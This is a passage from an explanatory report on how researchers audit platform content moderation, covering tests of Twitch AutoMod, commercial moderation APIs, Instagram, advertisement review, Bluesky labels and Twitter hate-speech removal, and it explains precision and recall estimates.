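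With all the filters on, the system was more likely to catch hate against men, Black people and people with mental disabilities. In DynaHate, however, the auditors built the group for men from messages about gay, Asian and Black men, so it does not measure hostility to men in general. The result for mental disability varied greatly by dataset, and on some material the filters missed 98% of the hate against this group.

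The list of banned words probably explains at least part of the result for Black people. Variants of one racist slur were the most common words in the vanished messages. When the auditors switched off the race, ethnicity and religion filter, pre-filtering accounted for 37.4% of the recall on hate against Black people in SBIC and DynaHate, but only 8.6% for Muslims and 6.1% for Jews. A list can protect one group fairly well but do little for another whose abusers use different words.

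### Changing one thing at a time

Recall figures show how often a filter fails but not why. Shukla and colleagues found, with the help of a language model, that 89.8% of the missed messages contained no swear words. About 73% of the acceptable DynaHate messages that AutoMod blocked contained them. This suggests that AutoMod reacts to particular words, but messages with swear words may also differ from others in ways such as topic, length and tone.

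A paired test deals with this problem by sending two versions of a message that differ in one respect. If the filter always returns the same result for the same text, any difference in how it treats the two versions must come from that change. The earlier repetitions suggested that AutoMod was consistent in this way.

The auditors took 110 SBIC messages that AutoMod had missed and checked by hand that each was offensive but contained no slur. A program then replaced the name of the group in each message with a slur for the same group. In a joke about Muslims, for example, only the word "Muslim" changed. Twitch blocked all 110 new versions.

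Both versions of each message were hateful, so a good filter would have blocked both. The slur made the message more offensive, so a higher score would be reasonable. The filter failed because the rest of the message, which carried the hateful meaning, was not enough to get it blocked. The test does not show which part of Twitch's system responded to the slur, because Shukla and colleagues don't report how many of the 110 vanished before AutoMod could check them. It also does not prove that AutoMod is just a word list, since a trained classifier can also learn to give a few words too much weight.

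If Twitch's system relies on words more than meaning, it should also make the opposite mistake and block harmless messages that contain sensitive words. Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise forbidden terms when people clearly use them in an empowering way or as terms of endearment. To test for this mistake, the auditors chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had the language model GPT-4o write educational, empowering or neutral sentences around them. One described ISIS as a terrorist organisation and called for people to learn about its dangers. Another said that all LGBTQ people should live freely.

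AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at level 2, the middle setting, and 98.5% at the maximum. The auditors deliberately picked phrases likely to be blocked by mistake, so these percentages are far above the overall false positive rate of 16% and do not estimate how often AutoMod blocks friendly messages in general. The design was also weaker than that of the slur test because the sentences had no hateful counterparts. Even so, the two results together are hard to explain unless the filter relies much more on wording than on meaning. AutoMod was also sensitive to small changes in spelling, although it recognised most altered forms of some very common slurs.

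A streamer could allow the sensitive phrases, but then hateful messages containing them would also get through. Lowering the strictness would not help much either, since the filter blocked the educational sentences at the middle setting and let implicit hate through at every setting.

### Testing moderation APIs

Many websites use another organization's classifier, paid or free, through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send text to another and get an answer back. Shukla and colleagues used Twitch's APIs only to post in the chat and read the results. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the classifiers behind five commercial moderation APIs, with about five million queries between March and August 2024.

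They used SBIC and ToxiGen, as the Twitch audit did, along with two datasets of more explicit hate speech. Half the messages in each dataset were hateful. The table shows the errors on SBIC and on Civil Comments, a collection of longer comments.

| Service | SBIC: hate missed | SBIC: acceptable text flagged | Civil Comments: hate missed | Civil Comments: acceptable text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
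| Amazon Comprehend | 25.1% | 12.9% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Google Natural Language | 22.4% | 50.3% | 1.8% | 58.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 42.0% | 32.0% | 28.1% | 20.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 53.4% | 9.0% | 25.6% | 17.1% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw, part of Google) | 55.0% | 21.8% | 20.9% | 3.3% |

Google's service missed almost no hate on Civil Comments, but only because it flagged most of the acceptable comments too. Its results for some groups were extreme. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were acceptable. All five services missed more hate on SBIC than on Civil Comments, which fits the Twitch finding that implicit hate is harder to catch.

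Unlike AutoMod, these APIs return a score for each text, so auditors can check whether a classifier has trouble telling hateful texts from acceptable ones or whether its threshold is in the wrong place. Hartmann and colleagues measured ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements, but its AUC was 82.9%. It often scored hateful statements higher than acceptable ones, but still below the threshold. A website could catch more of them by lowering the threshold, but it would also get more false positives.

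A classifier can score misleadingly well on familiar test material. Perspective's AUC was 97.2% on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw itself published, which is close to the 97% to 99% that Jigsaw reports from its own tests. On the other three datasets, it was between 70% and 83%.

### Swapping the group in a sentence

Hartmann and colleagues ran a different paired test. They took a sentence that mentioned a marginalised group, swapped in the corresponding dominant group and compared the scores. "My neighbour is gay" and "my neighbour is straight" (an invented pair) should score the same. The measure is simply

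difference = score with the dominant group − score with the marginalised group

A negative result means the classifier rates a text as more hateful when the text names the marginalised group. The audit used 34 pairs of terms in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts.

The average difference for "gay" was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to change many decisions. If a sentence about a straight neighbour scored 0.35, the same sentence about a gay neighbour would score 0.59 and cross a threshold of 0.5. LGBTQIA+ terms raised the scores from every service. Scores for Latinx people were usually slightly lower than for the white comparison group, which may mean that the services were trained on too few examples of anti-Latinx hate. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

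Swapping groups avoids a weakness of ordinary error rates. If a dataset contains more borderline statements about Muslims than about women, a classifier will make more mistakes on the statements about Muslims even if it treats the two groups alike. In a swapped pair, only the group differs. The method assumes that the swap doesn't otherwise change the meaning. This assumption often fails for jokes and stereotypes, so Hartmann and colleagues mostly used short, direct sentences.

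The two methods did not always agree. The researchers expected Google's filter to react strongly to Muslim identity terms because of its high false positive rates, but the swaps did not produce a strong reaction. The researchers suggest that other words that often appear in the same posts, such as "Islam", may have caused the false positives.

They also estimated how much each word had contributed to a wrong decision by masking words and recording how the score changed. Words such as "gay" and "jews" often pushed acceptable statements towards a hate label, while pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful ones to pass. Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the errors. They judged that between 7% and 12% of the supposed misses, depending on the service, were not hateful, contrary to the dataset's labels. Some of AutoMod's supposed errors on the same datasets probably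 also come from disputable labels, but far too few to explain a recall of 7%.

### Why an API test is not a test of a live platform

An auditor who tests only a moderation API learns how it scores a comment but not what happens to the comment, because each website decides how to use the score. Suppose a newspaper and a gaming forum use the same API, and a comment scores 0.7 on both sites. The newspaper holds everything above 0.6 for a moderator, while the forum deletes everything above 0.9 and publishes the rest. The comment would wait for review at the newspaper but appear immediately on the forum.

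Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw advises against using Perspective without human oversight. A high error rate in the API may therefore do little harm on a site with careful moderators, but a lot on a site that deletes posts automatically. Moderators may also trust the software too much and repeat its mistakes.

The Twitch audit comes closer to real conditions because it tested a finished product with Twitch's own thresholds. It also detected the pre-filtering, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed. But the streams had no audience and no moderators reviewing the queue, and the auditors left out Smart Detection, an optional feature that learns from a channel's own moderators.

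Shukla and colleagues describe the two audits' findings as almost identical, since both found that filters missed implicit hate and blocked harmless uses of sensitive words. The agreement is reassuring, but the audits share two datasets, so any flaws in those would affect both.

### Twitch's response

Shukla and colleagues sent their findings to Twitch before publication. They do not report a reply or any resulting change to AutoMod.

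Twitch replaced PubSub, the feed that the audit's log bot read, with EventSub, which covers the same events. Twitch's *Legacy PubSub deprecation and shutdown timeline* set 14 April 2025 as the earliest date for closing PubSub. Twitch gave developers a year's notice, so it announced the change before the tests began and was not reacting to the audit. To find out whether AutoMod has improved since January 2025, someone would have to rebuild the log bot, but could then send the same messages again and compare the results.

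## Submitting test images, advertisements and accounts

Images, videos and advertisements are harder to test in bulk than chat messages. Auditors have to make each item, upload it through the form that ordinary users or advertisers use, and wait for a decision that comes without a score or a moderation log. Most of these tests therefore use a few dozen items, compared with more than 107,000 in the Twitch audit. But they cover parts of the pipeline that a chat filter lacks, such as image classifiers and the review of advertisements before they run.

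### Self-harm images in a private network

Digitalt Ansvar (2024), a Danish group that campaigns on digital safety, tested whether Instagram removes images of self-harm. Meta's rules ban all graphic images of self-harm and content that encourages it, and the company says it uses AI to find such posts.

The group created ten Instagram profiles that followed each other and commented on each other's posts. Five were registered as under 18. All ten were private, so other users could not see the material. The researchers staged the pictures with practical effects because they considered it unethical to use real self-harm images or images generated by an AI model trained on them.

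They posted in four rounds, seven days apart, and made each round more explicit than the last. This should have revealed the point at which Instagram began to act, but Instagram removed none of the 85 posts. It also sent no warnings and never suggested that the account holders seek help. The table covers the 81 images but not the four videos, which were posted in the last round.

| Round | What the images contained | Images | Removed by Instagram | Flagged by a comparison classifier |
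|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text mentioning self-harm on a non-explicit picture | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A self-harm scene without blood | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | A self-harm scene without blood, plus text | 19 | 0 | 11 |
| 4 | Severe self-harm with blood, plus text | 16 | 0 | 14 |

Because Instagram removed none of the images, the researchers could not tell which features of an image its software responds to. They also could not tell whether the software had failed to recognise the images or Meta had chosen not to act on them. To investigate, they ran the same images through another classifier already trained to recognise self-harm. It rates severity as 0, 2, 4 or 6, and the researchers counted any score of 2 or more as a detection. It flagged 38% of all the images and 88% of the most explicit ones. It cannot read text, which explains why it flagged none of the images in the first round.

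Digitalt Ansvar concluded that the technology exists and that Instagram chooses not to use it. The first claim is better supported than the second. The researchers did not test the classifier on harmless images, so its false positive rate is unknown. A classifier that flagged every picture with blood would also do well on the fourth round, but it would flag nosebleeds and Halloween make-up too. Meta may have a similar classifier but set a high threshold for flagging images, or it may check private accounts less strictly.

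The first-round posts may not have broken Meta's rules, since mentioning self-harm is different from encouraging it. Instagram's failure to remove the 20 posts in the last round is much harder to excuse. It also left up comments that openly encouraged self-harm, although a simple keyword filter could have flagged many of them for review.

Digitalt Ansvar contrasts its result with Meta's statement that it finds 99.7% of self-harm content before anyone reports it. Both can be true, because Meta calculates that percentage from the posts it eventually acts on, which excludes any post that neither its software nor its users catch.

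### Advertisements withdrawn before publication

Auditors can use advertisements to test moderation without showing harmful material to anyone. Platforms say they review an advertisement before it runs, so auditors can submit one that breaks the rules, record the platform's decision and delete the advertisement before its start date. The campaign group Global Witness has used this method in many countries.

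Most platforms did poorly in Global Witness's early tests. In 2022, Facebook failed to catch advertisements that gave the wrong date for Brazil's election, and Fortune (2022) reported that this was the group's fourth such test of Meta. Later that year, Global Witness repeated the test with a university research group before the US midterm elections. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *TikTok and Facebook fail to detect election disinformation in the U.S* reports that only YouTube caught the advertisements and suspended the channel behind them, though it had approved similar ones in Brazil. In South Africa in 2023, Facebook and TikTok approved all 40 advertisements containing hate speech against women journalists, according to RTÉ's *Hate speech ads approved on social media, investigation finds*.

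The table shows three of the group's tests from 2024, all with false claims about elections. A dash marks a platform outside the test.

| Election | Advertisements per platform | TikTok approved | YouTube approved | Facebook approved | X approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, tested in Ireland | 16 | 16 | 2 | – | 0 |
| US presidential, October | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 | – |
| Irish general, November | 28 | 11 | – | – | – |

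Global Witness' *Ticked off* covers a test of 16 advertisements that broke social media platforms' own policies and contained material that EU rules warn against. X stopped all 16 and suspended the account. RTÉ's *TikTok approved election disinformation ads targeting Ireland* reported TikTok's response that it had introduced new practices for moderating political advertisements.

The new practices seemed to work at first. Before the British election that summer, TikTok and YouTube rejected every test advertisement or suspended the accounts that submitted them. But TikTok approved half of the American advertisements in October and 11 of the 28 Irish ones in November. The tests used different claims, languages and accounts, so they cannot show whether TikTok's system got worse again or the later advertisements were harder to detect.

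The November test is the most informative because it compared two languages. Global Witness made 14 videos and submitted each in English and Irish. The videos claimed, among other things, that people could vote on Facebook and that voters needed proof of two Covid-19 vaccinations. TikTok approved three in English and eight in Irish. The difference suggests that TikTok's moderation was weaker in Irish, although 14 pairs is a small sample.

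TikTok acknowledged that all 28 advertisements broke its rules, according to The Journal's *TikTok approved 'obvious' election-related disinformation ads, including in Irish language* (2024). This settles how the advertisements should have been classified, which is often the most disputed part of an audit. The test's difficulty is more debatable. Global Witness called it "a very easy test", but Euronews (2024) reported that the videos used "algospeak", characters and symbols chosen to get past automated moderation. A human reviewer would have understood the messages at once, but software might have recognised more of them if they had used ordinary spelling.

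### A harmless advertisement as a control

Amnesty International used the same method on Facebook before Brazil's 2026 presidential election (*Brazil*, 2026). It submitted 15 advertisements in Brazilian Portuguese, 14 containing disinformation and a neutral one as a control. Some of the false ones gave incorrect voting instructions, and others called for the military to take power. Amnesty submitted the advertisements from London, through an account that had not completed Meta's identity check, and scheduled them for a future date so that it could cancel them before they ran.

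Facebook approved eight of the 14 false advertisements. It rejected the other six, saying that they appeared to concern politics and that the account had not verified its identity. Because it also rejected the neutral advertisement on these grounds, the six rejections are not evidence that it recognised any of the falsehoods. The test could not show whether Facebook would have rejected any of the six for their content if the account had been verified.

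The same results are better evidence about the separate classifier that identifies political advertisements. All 15 advertisements were about the election, and Facebook identified seven of them as political, a recall of 47%. Amnesty also reports that Facebook stopped five of seven advertisements that attacked opponents as criminals or traitors, but only one of four with military rhetoric. This difference probably reflects which advertisements the software classified as political, not which ones it identified as false. Meta did not respond to Amnesty's letter of 21 July.

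### Would later checks have caught them?

Platforms usually reply that approval does not mean an advertisement will run. After the American test, TikTok told Fortune (2024) that four advertisements had been "incorrectly approved during the first stage of moderation" but never ran. After the Irish test, it said that an advertisement may receive further review once users report it or the platform has shown it a certain number of times. An advertisement that the auditor deletes before it runs cannot trigger those checks.

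TikTok is right that these tests measure only the first stage. In the American test, YouTube approved four of the eight advertisements but would not publish any of them until the advertiser provided identification. That requirement would stop an anonymous troll, but perhaps not a campaign willing to identify itself.

However, TikTok's description also implies that some people have to see a false advertisement before the later checks begin. The questions are then how many people see it and how reliably the checks work.

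Global Witness tested the checks TikTok makes when an advertisement goes live by letting harmless advertisements run. TikTok bans political advertising, so even a truthful reminder to vote breaks its rules. eNCA's *TikTok fails 'disinformation test' before EU vote, study shows* reports that in the first Irish test the group spent £10 on one such advertisement, which received 12,000 impressions. In November it submitted two more that gave the correct election date, one in each language. TikTok approved them, and Global Witness concluded that there were also gaps in the checks made when an advertisement goes live, according to Silicon Republic's *TikTok fails to stop political disinformation in Ireland* (2024).

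These results weaken TikTok's defence but do not refute it. They involve only three advertisements, and the later checks may prioritise more serious violations. Users are also unlikely to complain about a correct election date, but might complain about an instruction to vote on Facebook.

Advertisements from real rule-breakers are better evidence than test advertisements because they actually ran. Between February and the summer of 2026, Indicator counted at least 11,336 advertisements on Meta's platforms for "nudifiers", AI tools that undress people in photos. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and took no action against the other 1,616. The advertisements had reached millions of users by the time Meta acted.

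In 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified more than 300 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that contained suspected AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, some based on photos of real children. According to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026), Meta had removed about half by 1 September and removed the rest only after someone alerted it. The advertisements had reached more than 29,000 people.

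Later checks therefore catch many advertisements, and the share that a platform approves in a test is likely to exceed the share that would stay up indefinitely. But removing an advertisement with a false voting date does little good if most of its audience has already seen it. The evidence from Meta concerns sexual material, not election claims. It also leaves out every advertisement that Meta rejected before it ran, so auditors cannot use it to calculate an error rate for the first review and still need to submit advertisements themselves.

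### The same image as an advertisement and as a post

An approval alone does not show why a platform accepted a forbidden image. AI Forensics' *Pay-to-Play* (2025) narrowed down the possible reasons by comparing two ways of submitting content to the same platform.

AI Forensics found more than 3,000 pornographic advertisements that Meta had approved and distributed over the previous year, despite its ban on adult content. The count alone does not show how many others Meta rejected, or whether its software could have recognised the ones it approved. Meta did remove identical images when ordinary accounts posted them.

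The removals show that Meta considers the images forbidden and can detect them. The image is the same in both cases, so the different result must have another cause, such as a separate classifier for advertisements, a higher threshold, or a list of known files that Meta checks only for ordinary posts.

Suppose an auditor submits the same 100 forbidden images as posts and as advertisements (these numbers are invented). The platform removes 90 of the posts but rejects only 20 of the advertisements. From the advertisements alone, the auditor would learn only that 80 got through. Because the same images were also posted, the auditor knows that the platform removed at least 70 of those 80 as posts, so an inability to recognise them cannot be the main explanation.

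AI Forensics' test provides stronger evidence than Digitalt Ansvar's comparison classifier. The Danish group showed that someone else's software could detect many of its images, but it did not know how often that software would wrongly flag harmless ones. AI Forensics compared Meta's moderation with the systems and thresholds that Meta already applies to the public's posts.

The paired uploads do not prove that Meta tolerates pornography for the money, because advertisements and posts may go through systems that different teams built at different times. The order of the uploads can also affect the result. If people report an image that first ran as an advertisement, Meta may add it to its list of known files and remove the later post only because it matches that list. An auditor could control for this by using new images and choosing at random whether to submit the advertisement or the post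 first.

### Political advertisements since 2022

*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat et al., 2022) was much larger and analysed 33.8 million advertisements that had already run instead of submitting new ones. Facebook required advertisers to declare political advertisements and tried to detect those they had not declared. Worldwide, Facebook missed 61% more advertisements than it detected, and 55% of those it detected in the US were not political.

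Global Witness's method submits only forbidden advertisements, so it can count misses but not false alarms, whereas Le Pochat and colleagues could count both.

Meta and Google have since banned all political advertising in the EU. If they fail to detect a political advertisement there now, a forbidden advertisement runs, whereas in 2022 the advertisement usually just ran without the required disclosure.

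The bans have not been very effective. Liberties, a European civil-liberties group, monitored Hungary's April 2026 election and found that advertisers evaded the bans by leaving advertisements undeclared or using proxy pages. Carolan (2026) describes similar research on Cyprus's May election, which found that Meta and TikTok repeatedly sold political advertisements despite their bans. Candidates bought many of them through their official accounts, which should have made the advertisements easy to identify.

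A case from Hungary shows that classifying advertisements correctly is not always enough to stop a campaign that breaks the rules. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* describes a Facebook page that ran 121 political advertisements between 20 February and 10 April 2026 to promote five AI-generated videos. Meta classified all 121 as political and removed them individually, but the campaign continued for seven weeks. Meta would have scored 100% on this page in an audit of the classifier alone, because the failure was in how it handled an advertiser who kept breaking the same rule.

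### Test accounts and child-safety features

Test accounts registered to children can show whether the protections that a platform advertises work. *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* (Duffy, 2026) reported on an assessment of this kind in June 2026. The figure in the headline is not an error rate for content classifiers, because many child-safety features do not need a classifier.

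Some safety features are simple settings. A platform might make every 13-year-old's account private, or block messages to it from unknown adults. An auditor can test the message block by opening an adult account and trying to message a 13-year-old's account. If the message arrives, the feature has failed in that case, whatever the message contains. The cause could be a programming error or an exception in the rules, but not a classifier misclassifying the text.

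Other features, such as blurring nude images in messages or hiding self-harm posts from search results, require the platform to recognise the content first. To test them, an auditor needs many different examples, including harmless ones such as beach photos, and should report misses and false alarms separately. Counting both a broken message setting and a classifier with 80% recall as features that "failed" would be misleading.

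It is not always obvious which kind of feature an auditor is testing. Digitalt Ansvar opened two more Instagram accounts, both registered to 13-year-olds, and had each follow one profile in its self-harm network. Instagram then suggested the other profiles in the network to both accounts. It could have chosen them based on who followed whom, without analysing any images. But if a classifier had recognised the self-harm posts, Instagram could have used its results to exclude those profiles.

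## Measuring errors in posts that are already public

Auditors can also estimate a platform's errors without posting anything, by having people judge a random sample of real posts and checking what the platform did with each. Unlike the AutoMod test messages, such a sample reflects what users write. But most real posts are harmless, so annotators have to read many to find a few violations.

Measuring precision and recall requires different samples. To measure precision, auditors sample posts that the platform has acted on, which outsiders can rarely do. To measure recall, they have to sample from all posts, because the missed violations are among those the platform did not act on.

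### Bluesky's public moderation log

Bluesky, a Twitter-like network with about 40 million users, makes both samples possible. It runs on an open protocol and publishes two streams of data. One, the firehose, contains every new post. The other lists every label that the company's moderation service applies, with the post's address and the time. Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app hides the post, puts a warning over it or only displays the label. A labelled post usually stays online, so auditors can read it and decide whether they agree with the label.

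Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, used the two streams to audit Bluesky's moderation in 2025. They took 1,000 labelled posts, about 111 for each of nine types of harm, and another 1,000 at random from the firehose. Two of the researchers judged each post safe or unsafe under Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 91% of the posts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, which uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

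The annotators judged 83.7% of the labelled posts unsafe, a precision of 0.837. This average gives the nine labels equal weight, although Bluesky applied "porn" to 7.4 million posts in the data and "threat" to fewer than 12,000. If each label counted in proportion to its use, precision would be about 0.95.

Precision was 1.000 for "porn" but only 0.667 for "intolerant" and 0.509 for "rude". Some of the apparent errors may be the annotators' mistakes. Nearly all the "rude" posts were replies, and the annotators saw each one without the surrounding conversation, which Bluesky's moderators may have read. The annotators agreed with Bluesky on 90.9% of the original posts but only 71.5% of the replies.

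### Calculating recall

In the random sample, the annotators judged 27 of the 1,000 posts unsafe. Bluesky had labelled six of the 27 and missed 21. So

recall = unsafe posts that Bluesky labelled ÷ all unsafe posts = 6 ÷ 27 = 0.222

Singh and colleagues also say that their annotators identified 4.5 times more harmful content than Bluesky did. This is the same result with the ratio inverted (27 ÷ 6 = 4.5), though strictly it means 4.5 times as much, not 4.5 times more. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a related study, expresses the gap as shares of a random sample of posts, of which people judged 2.7% unsafe and Bluesky flagged 0.6%.

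The two figures match only because the annotators agreed with all six of Bluesky's labels in the random sample. If Bluesky had also labelled three harmless posts, the annotators would have found three times as many unsafe posts as the nine Bluesky flagged, but recall would still be 6 ÷ 27.

The recall estimate is based on only 27 unsafe posts, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.11 to 0.41. The annotators would have had to read about 10,000 posts to find ten times as many unsafe ones.

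Recall was also higher in categories that software usually labels, such as pornography, where Bluesky caught six of the ten unsafe posts. It caught none of the other 17, which were in categories that people usually label, such as rudeness and threats. Its reviewers mostly see posts that someone has reported.

Singh and colleagues used the time between a post and its label to infer which labels were automated. The median delay was 5.5 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude", and Bluesky's transparency report largely confirms their classification. The delays also affect how long auditors have to wait, because anyone who checked for "rude" labels a week after each post went up would wrongly count as missed more than half of the posts that Bluesky would eventually give that label.

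### Why the software missed some images

Few platforms let outsiders investigate why a classifier missed something, but Bluesky has published the code that turns image scores into labels. A commercial classifier from the company Hive scores each image for about a hundred visual concepts, and the code uses some of those scores. For example, a self-harm score of at least 0.96 triggers the self-harm label.

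Singh and colleagues took 336 images that Bluesky had labelled, found the most similar unlabelled image for each, and ran both sets through Hive and the published rules. The code for those rules dates from 2024, but it flagged 93% of the labelled images, so it seems a fair approximation of the live system. Among the unlabelled images, the annotators found 36 unsafe ones that the code also failed to flag.

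Of the 36 images, 22 had a relevant score above 0.55 but below the threshold. The other 14 scored highly only on concepts that Bluesky's rules ignore. A lower threshold might catch the 22, but catching the other 14 would require new rules. The 36 images do not show how often Bluesky misses harmful images in general, because the researchers chose images that resembled harmful ones.

### One day on Twitter

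Twitter had no public log like Bluesky's, so auditors had to infer removals from what later went missing. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) started with a copy of all 375 million public tweets, including retweets, from a 24-hour period on 21 September 2022. Another research team had collected each tweet about ten minutes after it appeared. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, about five weeks after that period, so the study is weak evidence about X today.

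Native speakers annotated 540,000 tweets, with three people labeling each one. The main results come from random samples of 30,000 tweets in each of eight languages, 240,000 in all. In these samples, the annotators applied Twitter's policy at the time and found 706 hateful tweets, an average of 0.29% across the languages. At that rate, about 225,000 new hateful tweets would be posted in those languages each day.

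In February 2023, the researchers used Twitter's Compliance API, which reports whether tweets and accounts still exist, to check each tweet in the sample. They counted a tweet as removed if someone had deleted it or Twitter had suspended the account.

| Type of tweet | Number in sample | Removed after five months | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 706 | 144 | 20.4% |
| Violent hate speech (included above) | 60 | 12 | 20.0% |
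| Adult content | 1,269 | 635 | 50.0% |
| Scams | 147 | 83 | 56.5% |

Almost 80% of the hateful tweets were still on Twitter. The other 20.4% is an upper bound on the share that Twitter removed, because the API did not distinguish tweets that Twitter deleted from those that users deleted themselves. The lower bound is 8.6%, the share removed through account suspensions, which only Twitter could impose.

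Even some of those removals may have had nothing to do with hate. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted a hateful tweet in the sample and 8.2% of the others. Hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than otherwise similar tweets, a difference that could be due to chance. But in a separate comparison that accounted for users' other tweets, posting hate raised the odds of suspension by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 4.6 for scams and adult content.

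The change of owner complicates the result less than it might seem. If the new management removed some of the 144 tweets, the old team removed even fewer. The new management also restored some suspended accounts, but none of those that Tonneau and colleagues could identify had posted a hateful tweet in the sample. The old team might have removed more if it had stayed the full five months, though most moderation probably happens in the first weeks.

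### Whether more reviewers would have helped

Tonneau and colleagues also asked whether Twitter could have done much better. They ran publicly available classifiers on the annotated tweets and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. Many of the tweets the classifiers wrongly flagged were rude but not hateful. GPT-5.1, a language model released long after the tweets, caught most of the hateful tweets but wrongly flagged a far larger number of acceptable ones, though newer models may do better.

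The classifiers were more useful for ranking. On average, half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores, so people could find much of the hate by reading a small part of the total. The researchers simulated this arrangement. Software ranked the tweets by hate score and early engagement (likes, replies and shares), and moderators read from the top of the list. The number they could read in a day was

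tweets reviewed = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per tweet

If 300 moderators (an invented number) each review 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and each tweet needs three reviewers, they can review 80,000 tweets a day.

The researchers used a report Twitter published in 2023 to estimate how many moderators it had. In the simulation, that many moderators would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and $21 million a year for German. Both costs are well below the maximum fines under the UK's Online Safety Act and the German law then in force. For all eight languages, the cost rises to 7.9% of revenue. Reducing engagement costs much less than reducing the number of hateful tweets, because two thirds of those tweets attracted no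 early engagement and about a tenth attracted 80% of it.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persisted because of how Twitter allocated its resources, not because of technical limits. The simulation supports this only in part. It assumes that moderators act in time and decide correctly. It also ranks tweets and measures the benefit of moderation using engagement from the first ten minutes, but moderators who wait for that data can't prevent the engagement it records. Early engagement is therefore a proxy for later engagement. The simulation provides good evidence that Twitter could have afforded to do more, but it can't show why Twitter didn't.

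### When annotators disagree

These recall estimates depend on the annotators' judgement of what is hateful or unsafe. In the Twitter study, annotators agreed only moderately on whether a tweet was hateful, offensive or neutral, scoring 0.50 on a version of kappa for three annotators. Agreement ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish.

When violations are rare, even a few mistaken judgements can distort recall. If annotators wrongly called one in a thousand acceptable tweets hateful, a sample of 240,000 would contain about 240 false cases, a third as many as the 706 the study counted. Twitter would rightly have left most of them up, so its recall would look worse than it was. The Bluesky result would also change if five of the 21 missed posts were acceptable after all, with recall rising from 0.22 to 0.27.

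To limit such errors, Tonneau and colleagues used the annotators' majority vote, and the lead researcher reviewed every tweet that any annotator had marked as hateful. This gave one person's judgement a lot of weight. But disputed cases do not seem to explain the low removal rate. The rate was 21.3% for tweets that one annotator had marked as hateful, 22.5% for those marked by two and 20.4% for those marked by all three.

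### Posts that disappear before collection

Auditors can easily miss a platform's fastest removals. Suppose users publish 100 violating posts and the platform removes 60 of them within a minute. Auditors who collect their sample ten minutes later will find only the other 40. If those all stay online, the auditors will estimate a recall of zero, although the true figure is 60%.

The Twitter data has this ten-minute gap. To see whether it mattered, Tonneau and colleagues searched all the collected tweets for nine phrases that explicitly call for killing members of a group. Five of the 90 matches were genuine hate, so Twitter had not caught everything in the first ten minutes, but a search of the surviving tweets cannot show how much it had caught. The removal rate of 20.4% therefore applies only to hate that stayed up for at least ten minutes.

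Bluesky's log keeps a record of a label even if the post later disappears, but auditors need the post to judge whether the label is correct. Singh and colleagues could retrieve the posts for only 10.7 million of the 15.7 million post labels from 2025. Their precision figure leaves out the rest, and the missing posts probably include some of the worst material.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a paper from Meta, points out that successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. If a platform removes 1,000 posts and restores 50 because the original decisions were wrong, its precision is at most 95%. Similarly, user reports that the platform confirms set a minimum for the number of violations it missed. The true numbers may be much higher, since many users never appeal or report anything.

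This kind of audit is getting harder because researchers are losing access to data. Tonneau and colleagues chose to study Twitter as it was before its sale because researchers could still collect data there on a large scale. They have published their annotations with tweet IDs but without the text, in line with X's terms. Anyone rechecking the judgements needs access to X and cannot retrieve tweets that have since disappeared. Research APIs provide some data from other platforms, but no large platform has a public log like Bluesky's.

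### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The nearest equivalent for large platforms is the DSA Transparency Database, the public collection of platforms' statements of reasons. In September 2026 the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated.

Each statement is a form in which the platform has to give the type of content, the category of violation and the facts behind the decision, according to the European Commission's *API and Schema*. The form also covers the restriction, such as removal, demotion or a label, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. Platforms must not include personal data, and outsiders cannot use the form to find the post. The form has a field for a content ID, but the Commission's example is a product barcode.

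An auditor therefore cannot check whether any of the decisions was right, and so cannot calculate precision. The database also leaves out missed violations, so the auditor cannot calculate recall either. It can show how many decisions platforms report, how quickly they made them and what reasons they gave.

Platforms often give vague reasons for their moderation decisions. The DSA requires the reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes that the law provides no benchmark for this. Most statements of reasons cite only a breach of the platform's terms.

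### Moderation around the 2024 European elections

*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) used the database to find out whether platforms changed their moderation around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. The platforms' risk assessments had described special measures for the elections. The study analysed 1.58 billion statements from the eight largest social media platforms between March and October, looking for changes in the number of decisions and in the time between a post and the decision on it.

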